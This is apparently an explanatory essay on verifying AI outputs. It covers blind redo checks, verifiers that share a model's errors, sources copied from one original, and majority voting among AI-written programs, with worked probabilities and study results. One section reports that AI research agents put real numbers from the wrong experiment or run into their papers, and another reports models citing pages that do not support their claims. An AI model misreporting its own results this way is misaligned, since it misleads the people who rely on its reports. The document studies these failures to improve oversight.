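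They attribute the drop to the quality of the writing. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models can make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a wrong result. Surface errors, as counted by another language model, became rarer as the models got better, which supports this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the verifier would make the same mistakes that remain in a strong model's work. Hiding the solution would help a great deal if a neat argument had persuaded the verifier, but not if the verifier would have overlooked the missing case on its own, because it would still reach the same wrong result. To find out which happened, one would have to give the same verifier the problem without the solution.

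Zhou and colleagues already have most of the data for that experiment. To measure each model's ability, they had it solve every problem 64 times without seeing any candidate solution. A program could compare those answers with the solutions the same model later judged, which would be a blind check by redoing the task. The main results do not include this comparison.

### How a redo trades misses for false alarms

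A short calculation shows what such a comparison might find. Let s be the chance that the checker solves a problem correctly on its own, and w the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the generator when the generator is wrong. If each problem has a single right answer, a blind redo has these rates:

share of right answers that match = s

share of wrong answers flagged = 1 − w

Suppose a generator gets 80 of 100 hard problems right, and the checker has s = 0.5 and w = 0.1. The blind check will flag 18 of the 20 wrong answers, but it will also flag 40 of the 80 right ones, so fewer than a third of its 58 flags will mark real errors.

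Suppose a verifier sees the solutions, accepts 90% of the right ones and rejects 17% of the wrong ones. It will flag 8 right answers and about 3 wrong ones. The reader has far fewer flagged answers to check, but the verifier misses 83% of the wrong answers.

Neither result is good, and which is worse depends on how serious a missed error would be. Blind checking works better for looking up a revenue figure. A competent checker with the filing might get 98% of such questions right, so it would wrongly flag only about 2 of every 100 correct figures. Hiding the answer does little harm when the checker can reliably find it alone, but does more as the task gets harder.

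### What a blind checker cannot do

It makes no sense to hide the answer when testing it is much easier than finding it. Zhou and colleagues mention prime factors. A checker who sees the claim that 8,633 = 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, while a blind checker has to search for the factors. With larger numbers the search becomes impractical, but the multiplication remains easy. A completed timetable or a route through a maze is also much easier to check than to find.

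A verifier that sees the answer can be useful even when it is far from perfect. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o read Gemma2-9B's and Gemma2-27B's solutions to 181 fairly easy mathematical problems and discard those it judged wrong. This filtering narrowed the smaller model's gap behind the larger one from 10.3 points to 2.5. The method works best on the output of weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to see.

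A blind checker also can't see the generator's reasoning. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that their experiments cover only directly stated facts, not mistakes in the steps of an argument. For example, a summary might say that revenue rose because the company opened new shops. A checker can confirm the revenue and the number of shops separately without testing whether the new shops caused the rise.

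Contradictions and gaps are hard to find for the same reason. In Song's study, reviewers who read the whole work could compare its parts. GPT-5.4, which also saw the request, found 53% of the planted contradictions, and Claude in a new session found 37%. They found only 21% and 19% of the missing functions. A checker that answers isolated questions doesn't read the work, so it can expose a contradiction only if it happens to be asked about both statements.

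A blind check may find an error without showing where it is. Suppose the filing lists quarterly revenues of 10.1, 10.9, 11.2 and 11.6 million, which total 43.8. If the generator copies the third figure as 12.1, its total will be 44.7. The checker will answer 43.8 and the comparer will report a mismatch, but neither total shows which quarter is wrong. A reviewer who can see the working will find the 12.1 in seconds.

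Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the generator copies the third figure as 12.1 and the fourth as 10.7, its total will still be 43.8 and will match. This does no harm if people use only the total. But if the quarterly figures later go into a chart, the chart will contain both errors, even though the figures seemed to have passed the check.

Separate questions about each quarter would catch both mistakes, because anyone adding up the year needs the same four figures. Mathematical proofs and long programs have no such fixed set of steps. Two people can prove the same theorem in different ways, so a line in one proof may have no counterpart in the other. Somebody has to read the proof to find the faulty line, but they can do that after the checker has saved its own answer.

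## Which errors can the checker find when it reads the same sources?

A checker that reads the same documents as the generator can find places where the generator misread them, but it usually cannot tell when a document itself is wrong. The table shows which of nine kinds of error each form of blind check would expose, assuming that the checker reads the same documents and makes no mistakes of its own.

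| Kind of error | Questions drawn from the output | Redoing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| A figure that the documents contradict | Yes | Yes, if the second answer includes the figure |
| A claim without support in the documents | Yes, if the checker abstains | Only a hint, because the second answer lacks the claim |
| A correct number attached to the wrong thing | Yes, if the question names the thing | Yes, if the second answer covers the same thing |
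| An omission | No | Yes, if the second answer includes the missing fact |
| A false statement in a document | No | No |
| An outdated document | No | No |
| A misleading selection of documents | No | No |
| A right answer reached by wrong reasoning | Only if there are questions about the steps | No |
| A matter of judgement | No | It may show a disagreement but cannot settle it |

The checker can find **a figure that the sources contradict**, such as the 48.3 million in the filing example, by answering a question about revenue. If it writes a second summary instead, the error shows up only if that summary also mentions revenue.

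A checker asked about **an unsupported claim**, such as the invented headcount, should abstain. A second summary would not mention a headcount, but that is weak evidence that the claim is unsupported, since any summary leaves out many facts that are in the filing.

**The checker can find a correct number attached to the wrong thing.** The filing lists 31 shops at the start of the year and 27 at the end, but the summary gives 31 as the year-end figure. The checker finds this error if it is asked for the number of shops at the end of the year, but might miss it if the question doesn't include a date.

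Suppose the summary omits a large loan due in March that the filing mentions. Questions drawn from the summary cannot reveal this omission, but a second summary written from the filing might. If each new summary has a 60% chance of mentioning the loan, three independent ones have a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance of revealing the omission. A safeguard that takes less work is a fixed list of questions that someone writes before the generator starts, for example about debts due within a year and legal claims against the company.

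A source document may itself contain a false statement. For example, a filing might say that a company owns its head office when it rents the building. The generator and the checker would both repeat the statement, and they could notice the error only if another passage contradicted it, such as a line for office rent.

**An outdated document** can lead the AI and the checker to the same wrong answer. Suppose a user asks how many shops the company has today. It has closed four since the filing came out, but the AI and the checker both answer 27. Including the date in the answer ("27 at the end of 2025") at least warns the reader that the number may have changed.

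**A misleading selection.** A user asks whether the company can pay its debts. The user supplies the filing and an optimistic letter from the chief executive, but not the auditor's warning that the company may run out of cash. Both models conclude that it can pay.

The checker can miss wrong reasoning that leads to a correct conclusion. Suppose a bank requires a company's debt to stay below three times its annual profit. The generator mistakenly uses the previous year's profit and concludes that the company meets the condition. The correct year's profit leads to the same conclusion, so the checker agrees. A question about which year's profit to use would expose the mistake, but the question writer can ask it only if the generator showed its reasoning.

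When two models differ on a matter of judgement, the comparer can only report the difference. For example, the generator might describe the company's debt as "manageable" while a second model describes it as "worrying".

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number attached to the wrong thing is easy to miss because it does appear in the sources. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in papers written by AI research agents. Nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems, and a public benchmark released their papers with the code, logs and result files.

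One of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions. A second researcher independently labelled 48 of them and agreed with the first on 45, after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Excluding settings and extraction errors left 211 reported results. The agents' files supported 158 of these. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

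| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline it was supposed to beat |
| An overhead of 1.57 times | The number of seconds one step took |
| A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

Searching the files for each number is therefore a poor test. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

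Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the result files. For example, one paper reports a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contains the entry "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, so both the words and the number match. The program then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different values such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies a number only if the words fit well and the reported value scores higher than every decoy.

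The program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them were right. But on papers set aside for the final test, it certified only about a third of the numbers that had support, and 19 of the 31 it did not certify had support. A number that the program does not verify is therefore not necessarily false, and the same is true when a blind checker abstains.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the model and the program accepted were right.

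Both methods start from the reported number, so neither is blind. A blind checker would receive the files and a question such as "What was the average error of the proposed method?" It would not see the reported value, 0.045, so it would have to find the right run and measure by their labels. This should work particularly well for finding misattributed numbers, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not try it.

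### Why agreement cannot confirm the source

A short calculation shows why two correct readings of one filing cannot confirm that a figure is true. Let T mean that the filing's figure is true, F that it is false, and M that the two answers match. By Bayes' rule,

odds of T after a match = odds of T before × P(M given T) / P(M given F).

If two readers read the same document perfectly, both probabilities on the right are 1, so a match does not change the odds that the figure is true. If one figure in 100 in such filings is false, then one in 100 of the figures that pass the check is false too. Adding more readers of the same filing does not change this. A match rules out only a misreading, so a blind check on shared documents tests whether the documents support a figure, not whether the figure is true.

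A match between the checker's answer and the AI's changes the odds that a figure is true only if a match is less likely when the figure is false. A second source could make it less likely, as could a flaw in the document that a careful reader would notice.

### Do models notice impossible numbers in their sources?

Sometimes a source contains a number that cannot be right, and a checker could in principle notice this without any other source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models notice such numbers. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources give conflicting estimates and the model has to settle on one number. The chats were about a company's customer retention rate, the return on an advertising campaign and the spread of a disease in a county.

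One of the four sources is an analyst who describes a plausible method. In some versions the analyst adds valid statistics, and in others the statistics are impossible for the study described. In the chat about customers, the analyst examined 2,400 accounts and reports that 75% stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple random sample of that size, the interval should extend on either side by about

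1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The analyst's interval extends by only 0.03 points, which would take about 8 million accounts.

The other two impossibilities require more specialised knowledge to recognise. The advertising study's 14 regions can be divided into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, so the smallest p-value such a comparison can give is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reports 0.00003. In the disease study, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two sets of measurements that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

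Pradhan and Goley first showed six models the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. All six models named the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five of them named the impossible correlation in at least 75%, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model named the impossible p-value in more than 23%.

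In the four-source chats, the researchers measured how far a model moved towards the analyst:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources).

A reliance value of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's number. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased reliance on the analyst. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. But describing a method that made no sense for the task hardly increased it.

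Sometimes a model noticed the flaw but relied on the claim anyway. In one chat, the analyst claimed that 49% of customers stayed, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, while the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but still estimated 52–55%, a reliance of 0.8 to 0.9.

Pradhan and Goley then tried three warnings. The first told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. The second told it to check that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that were not. The third was a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. The table shows reliance on the analyst with impossible statistics, then with valid statistics, and then the change each warning caused.

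| Model | No warning | Think critically | Check the statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | +0.01 / +0.03 | −0.24 / −0.05 | −0.39 / −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | +0.03 / +0.08 | −0.15 / −0.17 | −0.45 / −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | −0.01 / +0.04 | −0.04 / −0.03 | −0.01 / +0.12 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | −0.02 / −0.02 | −0.04 / −0.04 | +0.12 / +0.24 |
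| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | +0.08 / +0.11 | −0.19 / −0.16 | +0.05 / +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | −0.01 / +0.07 | −0.19 / −0.15 | −0.22 / −0.04 |

The general warning had almost no effect. The other two made some models rely less on the impossible statistics, but those models also relied less on the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism", which seems slightly too harsh for two of the models. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones, and Opus 4.5's reliance also fell much more for the impossible ones. But writing such a checklist requires knowing the flaw in advance. Newer models may do better.

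A checker that must find one figure in several documents is in much the same position as the models in the chats. It is therefore safer to examine the sources one at a time in a separate step, and to use ordinary code for anything a formula can test. Such programs existed before language models. The GRIM test, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention, flags averages that are impossible for the number of people in a study. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 cannot be right. The test does not reveal the right average, and it misses wrong averages that are mathematically possible.

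### A second judge with the same passages

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* shows how much a second verifier can help correct the first one's mistakes when both read the same passages. The first verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, rejected claims 606 times. The researchers audited every rejection by hand, and then a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged the same claims against the same passages.

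| What the audit found about the claim | Rejections by the first verifier | Also rejected by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts the guideline | 284 | 234 (82%) |
| It agrees with the guideline | 235 | 113 (48%) |
| It is right according to another source | 50 | 21 (42%) |
| It follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 15 (41%) |

The second judge withdrew about half of the first verifier's plain mistakes. If the system had acted only on claims that both rejected, 61% of its rejections would have been real errors instead of 47%. It would also have let through 50 real errors that the first verifier had caught.

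Of the 50 claims that were right according to another source, the second judge found only 2 supported, because that source was not among its passages. A claim that follows a different version of a guideline raises a similar problem. Rejecting the claim is useful if the passages come from the current version, but if someone has loaded the old version by mistake, both judges may reject a claim that is up to date.

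Both judges saw the claim, so neither was blind. The second judge was also the model that had written the answers, so it could make the same mistakes when judging them.

The second judge also examined 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted, and disputed 11 of them. In the review of 100 accepted claims mentioned earlier, the clinical expert found 3 errors among those 11 and 2 among the 89 others. Since disputed claims were 11% of the expert's sample but under 4% of the 300, the two groups need different weights:

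(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 0.032.

By this estimate, 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with a range of 95 to 963.

The errors were small shifts, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. Disputed claims were wrong more often than undisputed ones (27% against 2%), so a dispute is a sensible reason to call in a person. However, these rates are based on only five errors. The expert was asked whether the claims were clinically correct and could use medical knowledge from outside the passages, which neither judge was allowed to do. There was only one expert, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

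### Asking the same memory again

When a model answers from memory, the generator and checker both rely on what the model learned in training. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested whether questioning a model again from memory corrects its errors about chemicals and materials. They gave four models 528 prompts whose answers they could check against databases.

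In one condition, Chain-of-Verification without tools, a model answered questions about its own draft from memory. In another, a program picked out the model's claims and looked them up in a database. If a claim differed from the database, the program gave the model the database value and prompted it to correct the claim. The table gives the share of readable answers that were wrong. A space group describes a crystal's symmetry, and a formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

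| Subject | No check | Chain-of-Verification without tools | Database correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formulas | 21.7% | 18.8% | 4% |
| Crystal space groups | 5.8% | 6.0% | No significant gain |
| Formation energies | 31.3% | 29.5% | 24% |
| Isotope half-lives | 11.3% | Not tested | 0% |

The 29.5% figure is corrected for a type of minus sign that the grading program misread. Chain-of-Verification made little difference on any subject. A model that has never learned the formula of a recent drug will not be able to give it when asked in a separate question.

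The database also helped some models more than others. On formulas, Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 already made few mistakes, and their error rates hardly changed. These figures leave out answers from which the grading program could not read a formula. If those are counted as failures, 25% of formula answers still failed after correction.

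Polat and colleagues explain the uneven results with a formula. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong before the check, d the share of wrong answers that the program flags, and r the share of those that the model then corrects. Let f be the share of right answers that the program flags by mistake, and b the share of those that the model then spoils. The share of wrong answers after the check is

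e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b.

For molecular formulas, e = 0.22, d = 0.82 and r = 0.97. With few false flags, the predicted remaining error rate is 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045, close to the observed 4%. The models corrected at least 80% of flagged errors on each of the three chemistry subjects, but the program flagged only 19% of the errors in formation energies, so most of those remained.

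The databases that supplied the corrections also supplied the answers used for grading, so the 4% is the rate of disagreement with PubChem, a public database of chemicals. If PubChem has a formula wrong, a model that copies the error counts as correct. PubChem is probably much more reliable than a model's memory, but this experiment also measures whether a source supports the answer rather than whether the answer is true.

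### Separate retrieval, different sources, and measurement or calculation

There are several ways to give the checker evidence that the generator did not have.

| Remedy | What it can expose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The checker searches for its own documents | Outdated documents and one-sided selections | The search may find the wrong thing, or copies of the same document |
| The checker uses a different kind of source | False statements in the documents | The source may define the thing differently |
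| Someone measures the thing again | False statements about anything that can still be observed | The measurement may be inaccurate, or the thing may have changed |
| A program calculates the result | Wrong sums and impossible numbers | The inputs may be false |

**Separate retrieval** works well when a name leads to exactly one record. When Polat and colleagues replaced their prepared facts with live searches, the search found the right formula for all 141 compounds, and the error rate for formulas fell to 0.2%. For crystals, it found a structure in only 27 of 127 cases, and 7 of those were wrong. A search for rutile, one form of titanium dioxide, returned the structure of a different form because the program searched by chemical composition and took the most stable form. Error rates for space groups and formation energies barely changed, and the models gave no usable answer in more than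 half of the cases.

More searching does not necessarily help either. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links to their sources, and then opened the links. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to it, depending on the model. When the limit on searches and other tool calls was raised from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model judged whether each page supported the claim, after the researchers had calibrated it on a sample of its verdicts. The models were writing reports rather than checking single facts, but a checker that collects dozens of pages for one question could make similar errors.

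A different kind of source helps most when other people produced it for another purpose. Payroll records could expose a false headcount in a filing, and bank statements could expose false revenue. But both sources have to define the figure the same way. A filing may count two half-time employees as one, while the payroll lists both.

Polat and colleagues ran into this problem with band gaps, the energy that electrons in a material need before they can carry a current. The program flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The database contained values from a type of computer simulation that underestimates band gaps, so automatic correction would have replaced good numbers with worse ones. The comparer should therefore account for how each source defines and measures a quantity before it reports a mismatch.

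**Measurement** does not rely on documents. Someone can count the shops, weigh the shipment or run the program. This is the most direct way to find a false statement in a source, but it is expensive and not always possible, for example when the claim is about the number of customers last year.

**Calculation** takes little compute and can produce answers that a lookup cannot. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a fact that a database could supply, such as working out the mass of a molecule from its formula. Correcting only the fact did not help, partly because the models still made mistakes in later steps. Accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a difference small enough to be chance. When a program also computed the final answer from the verified fact, accuracy rose to 90%, though most of the gain came from one model, Qwen3-235B.

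A calculation cannot be more accurate than its inputs. If the filing misprints one quarter's revenue, a program that adds up the four quarters correctly will still produce a wrong total. The program can expose the misprint if the filing also prints the annual total and that figure differs from the program's sum.

### Several pages can copy one original

Even when the checker and the generator read different pages, the information on all of them may come from one source. Suppose a company has 1,020 employees, but its press release gives the number as 1,200. A news agency repeats the number, three newspapers print the agency's report, and a business directory copies the number from one of the newspapers. The generator reads the press release, and the checker finds the other five pages on the web. Neither model misreads anything, and they read none of the same pages, but their agreement is little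 evidence that the number is correct.

Bayes' rule shows how much copying between sources matters. Suppose again that one in 100 figures in the generator's source is false. The checker finds a second source that gives the correct figure 95% of the time and repeats the first source's false figures only 1% of the time. The two sources are then 95 times as likely to match when the figure is true as when it is false, so a match lowers the chance that the figure is false from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,400.

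Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the second source copied the first. The probability of a match is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 if the figure is true and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.802 if it is false. A match is only about 1.2 times as likely if the figure is true, so finding one lowers the chance that the figure is false from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 123.

The checker should therefore report each page's figure and where the page got it. A link or a phrase such as "according to the company" may lead back to the original. Identical wording, an unusual way of rounding or the same spelling mistake suggests copying, and publication dates show which page could have copied from which. Often a shared source leaves no visible sign, for example when two journalists separately phone the same press office. If every figure that can be traced comes from the press release, the five pages count as one source,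 and checking the payroll would provide better evidence than finding a sixth page.

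## How much does agreement prove if both can make the same mistake?

Even when the documents are accurate, a generator and a checker can misread them in the same way. If both take revenue from the previous year's column, their answers will match and the comparer will report no problem. The more often this happens, the weaker a match is as evidence. Researchers have measured this rate for exam questions, judgements, programs and numerical estimates.

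### The chance that an error passes

A wrong answer passes a blind check only if the generator gets the fact wrong, the checker gets it wrong too, and both give the same wrong answer. So

P(error passes) = P(generator wrong) × P(checker wrong given generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer given both wrong).

This assumes that each question has one right answer, that the checker never abstains and that the comparer makes no mistakes.

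Suppose the generator and the checker each get 10% of questions wrong, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the checker is wrong on 10% of the questions the generator gets wrong, so the chance that they agree on a wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006. If they tend to fail on the same questions, so that the checker is wrong on 60% of the questions the generator gets wrong, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

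| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only the generator wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only the checker wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 24 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 36 |
| Disagreements | 184 (18.4%) | 104 (10.4%) |
| Generator's errors caught | 94% | 64% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.74% | 4.0% |

The worse checker agrees with the generator on 89.6% of questions, and the better one on 81.6%. When the worse checker disagrees, the generator is also more likely to be wrong (64 of 104 disagreements, compared with 94 of 184 for the better checker). A team that used either measure to choose between them would pick the one that misses six times as many errors. In the extreme case, a checker that makes exactly the same mistakes as the generator always agrees with it and catches none of its errors.

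Two models' errors can cluster on the same questions even if the models have no misconception in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and neither model ever gets them wrong, while each gets 20% of the hard half wrong, independently of the other. Each model is wrong on 10% of all questions, but the checker is wrong on 20% of the questions the generator gets wrong, because all of those are hard. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that on three sets of language-comprehension questions, all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items, where independence predicts far fewer than one. The paper notes that differences in difficulty could also produce such clusters.

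If the verifier makes the same mistake as the model it checks, the error passes whether the cause is a shared misconception or a hard question. The cause does affect the remedy, because a different model may not share the misconception but may find the question just as hard.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures the last factor in the formula, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards: Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (349 models and 12,032 questions).

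| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both share a base architecture | not available | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

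The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Choosing a checker from another company helps a little, but on Helm accuracy mattered much more, and more accurate models overlapped more. An accurate checker can still be a good choice because it is wrong less often. Some pairs overlapped for no visible reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test.

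The overlap can be larger on specialised material. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

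These figures are all for multiple-choice questions, where every model sees the same tempting wrong options. Two models that each write down a number have far more ways to differ, but they will still give the same number if both read the same wrong column.

The middle factor, how often the checker is wrong when the generator is, matters just as much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known answer. They were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they failed on exactly the same pairs. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

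If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(checker wrong given generator wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e).

With e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, this gives 0.60, the value in the second worked case. Only two answers are possible here, so two models that are both wrong always agree. If one of these models checked another blind, it would therefore catch only about 40% of the other's errors. A model that checks its own answers this way can catch even fewer, as in Jin and colleagues' test on medical images, where the model's new answer usually matched its old error.

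A strong model can share fewer errors with a weaker model than with another strong one. Hossain and colleagues also tested three Gemini models and five small open-weight models. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. The leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small ones 34%. Putting these averages into the probability model gives a rough comparison of a small model and another company's leading model as checkers for a leading model.

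| Checker | Generator's errors caught | Right answers flagged, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from another company | about 52% | about 6% |
| A small open-weight model | about 57% | about 29% |

The small model would catch slightly more errors but raise about five times as many false alarms. It is independent, but it makes so many mistakes of its own that a person would spend most of the review time on correct answers.

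Shared errors also distort any attempt to measure a generator's accuracy with a blind redo. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The measured accuracy of a model is then its rate of agreement with the key, which differs from its true accuracy by

P(both wrong, same answer) − P(only the key model wrong).

When the model that supplies the answer key is much better than the model being measured, it is rarely wrong where the weaker model is right. Shared errors therefore have a larger effect and make the weaker model look better than it is. A model that is better than the key model loses credit wherever only the key model is wrong. In the experiment, each key model overrated the models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated the more accurate ones.

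### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

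In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They asked 23 models, running in five agent systems, for one program in each of three programming languages, 69 programs in all. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected number would have been about 115.

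One fault accounts for most of this. Two of the specification's 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Different agents made this mistake, in different languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Dai and colleagues' paired formal languages, described earlier, were meant to differ in more than syntax.

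Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs failed 387.44 times on average, and groups failed 130.99 times. The share that never failed was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups. But one program failed 10,469 times, which raised the average for single programs. Without it, that average would be about 173, much closer to the result for groups. Voting works well against such a program because the other two outvote it when it alone is wrong.

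It does not hide the shared fault. The worst groups all failed on 419 inputs, and the published totals fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs have a fault that affects those inputs. In that case 5,406 of the groups contain at least two such programs, and

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96,

nearly the whole average of 130.99. For a blind check by second implementation, this means that if the generator's program had the fault, a checker's program picked at random from the other 47 would have it too with a probability of 17/47, or 36%.

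A failure in this experiment means any wrong output, so two programs that fail on the same input may still give different results, and comparing them would detect the difference. The counts therefore describe the middle factor in the formula more directly than the last one.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026), found a similar pattern. Twelve models solved 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, for example, the expected overlap is 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 tests. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the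 largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%.

The study expresses the benefit of voting as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

| How the programs in a vote were chosen | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |

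Changing the model made the largest difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. But no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

In this study, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common. This may be partly because models that are weak at programming share simple mistakes. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from four models, while the strongest models avoided the mistake. However, the study did not include the largest models of its time, and the results of Hossain and colleagues suggest that leading models' remaining errors overlap heavily, at least when the models act as judges.

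Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw: they relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, instead of its layout. This is discouraging if you hope that models reason differently from one another. It is less discouraging for a blind check, because two programs with the same flaw can still give different results on some input, and a comparer needs only one such input to flag them.

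### Random error and shared bias

Asking the same question several times removes only some kinds of error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated these kinds using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen small and medium-sized models answered 529 such questions about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate that is ten times too high has an error of 1, and split each error into three parts:

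error = overall bias of the model + its usual error on this question + random variation.

Suppose the right answer is one million and a model replies 8, 10 and 12 million. Averaging the replies smooths out the variation between them but leaves an estimate about ten times too high. In the study, the part shared by all replies to a question made up a median of 90.6% of the variance, so averaging thirty replies reduced a model's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the replies had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

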